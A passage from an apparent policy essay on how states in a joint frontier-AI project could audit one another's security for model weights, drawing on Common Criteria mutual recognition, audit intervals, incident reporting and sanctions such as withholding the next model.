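Some defences remain almost as effective after a rival learns how they work. Good encryption stays secure when its design is public, and a rival who knows about a cable too slow to carry the weights out still can't use it to steal them. But patrol times and the identities of counter-intelligence sources have to remain secret. States that distrust each other would therefore find it easier to audit a standard that relied mainly on encryption and physical limits than one that relied on guards and informers.

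The most workable audit would probably have a mixed team inspect the empty building, then have testers whom both sides accept attack a dummy file. This would give good evidence of whether the defences can stop OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers. Confidence that they can stop OC5 attackers would still rest largely on engineers' arguments about the design.

### What the Common Criteria show about mutual acceptance

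An audit helps a joint project only if the other members accept the result. Many governments already accept one another's security evaluations of computer products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A laboratory tests the product, a national body certifies it, and other participating states accept the certificate without repeating the work. The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which involves basic testing, to EAL7, which requires formal mathematical methods.

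Under the arrangement of May 2000, participants recognised certificates up to EAL4. The current arrangement, which replaced it in September 2014, generally recognises them only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Evaluators at EAL2 test a product only against attackers with "basic" potential, the lowest grade in the standard. The main exception is for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, a common set of requirements and tests for one type of product. These profiles can draw on methods up to EAL4.

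The participants lowered the ceiling because a higher level had not guaranteed a comparable test. Manufacturers could largely choose which security claims the laboratory would examine, and laboratories in different countries could test similar products differently. Testing was also often slow and expensive. In 2012 the participants announced that they wanted comparable and reproducible results at a reasonable cost, which they expected to get by agreeing on detailed tests for each type of product.

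Members of a smaller European group, SOG-IS, recognised certificates at higher levels, up to EAL4 for most products and up to EAL7 for smart cards and certain hardware in tamper-resistant casings. They had developed shared methods of attack in those two fields, and accepted the higher certificates only from national bodies that had shown they could use these methods. The European Union began replacing the SOG-IS arrangement with its own certification scheme in 2025.

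A state can take part without its own testing industry. Common Criteria's *News and Events* records that Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" participant, which accepts other states' certificates but does not issue them. A small state could likewise begin in a joint project by relying on other members' audits while it trained its own auditors.

Governments have kept the right to refuse each other's security certificates for their most sensitive uses. SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999) states that members need not recognise a certificate when they want to use the product to protect classified information. An earlier text of the Common Criteria arrangement also lets participants decline certificates for particular applications. States that reserve this right for products such as firewalls are unlikely to give it up for a building that holds frontier weights.

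A data centre is also much harder to certify than a smart card, because laboratories in two countries can take apart the same model of card and compare results, but they cannot test the same guards under identical conditions. Gekker and colleagues call for research into whether different assessors of AI security reach the same conclusions, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. Until researchers answer those questions, a joint project could accept national certificates for chips, encryption devices and shielded racks, and use joint teams to audit whole sites.

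### After the weights arrive

A state that meets the standards on the day of the transfer may relax its defences afterwards. If one of them fails at a random moment, and each audit has a 50% chance of finding the failure, auditors would take 18 months on average to find it with yearly audits. With an audit every five years, the interval American officials aimed for when they surveyed allies, the average would be seven and a half years.

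The project would also need deadlines for repairs. Gekker and colleagues give the example of two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other high-priority ones, followed by a second test to confirm that the repair works. Some repairs, such as rebuilding a shielded wall, would take longer than two weeks, so the rules should also cover the period before the repair is finished. The entrant might have to shut the model down and lock up the encrypted weights while an inspector watched.

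Members should report incidents quickly even though nobody can take back stolen weights. In one scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, AI companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours of discovery. Prompt notice would let the other members check their own sites for the same flaw, warn likely victims and fix software that the stolen model could help attack.

A state that expects to lose its membership for reporting a theft has a strong reason to hide it. The penalty for concealment should therefore be much heavier than the penalty for a theft that the state reports at once. Mitch and colleagues found a similar approach in the American regimes, where overseers usually give an organisation time to fix a problem and reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

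Most ordinary sanctions become weaker once the entrant has a full copy of the weights. For the worst violations by an AI company, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, but a government may be able to absorb such a fine or refuse to pay it. Cutting off remote access does little to a state that can run the model itself. The founding members still control what the entrant has not yet received, most importantly the next model.

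The project could require entrants to be accredited again before it delivers each new model. An entrant that failed would receive no new models until it passed, and the founding members would not have to vote to punish an ally. Governments may postpone such a vote when they need the offender's help.

The expected loss from being refused the next model has to exceed the money a state can save by neglecting security. If neglect saves $400 million between models and audits have a 25% chance of catching it, a state that cares only about cost will comply if it values the next model at more than $1.6 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would lower that threshold to $800 million.

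Withholding the next model works best while models improve quickly. It has little effect on a state that is satisfied with its current model or already plans to leave the project. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so waiting might also let an excluded state recover much of what it lost.

The founding members could add other penalties that the entrant cannot easily escape. They could stop supplying replacement chips, which would gradually reduce how much the entrant could use its copy of the weights. They could also require the entrant to place a large deposit in a third country before the transfer and let an arbitration panel there decide whether the entrant forfeits it. Microsoft's agreement with G42 uses London arbitration in a similar way.

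An entrant would need protection, because the founding members could use secret findings as a pretext to withhold a model for political reasons. The entrant could have the right to a second audit by a different team, and the arbitrators could read both sets of findings.
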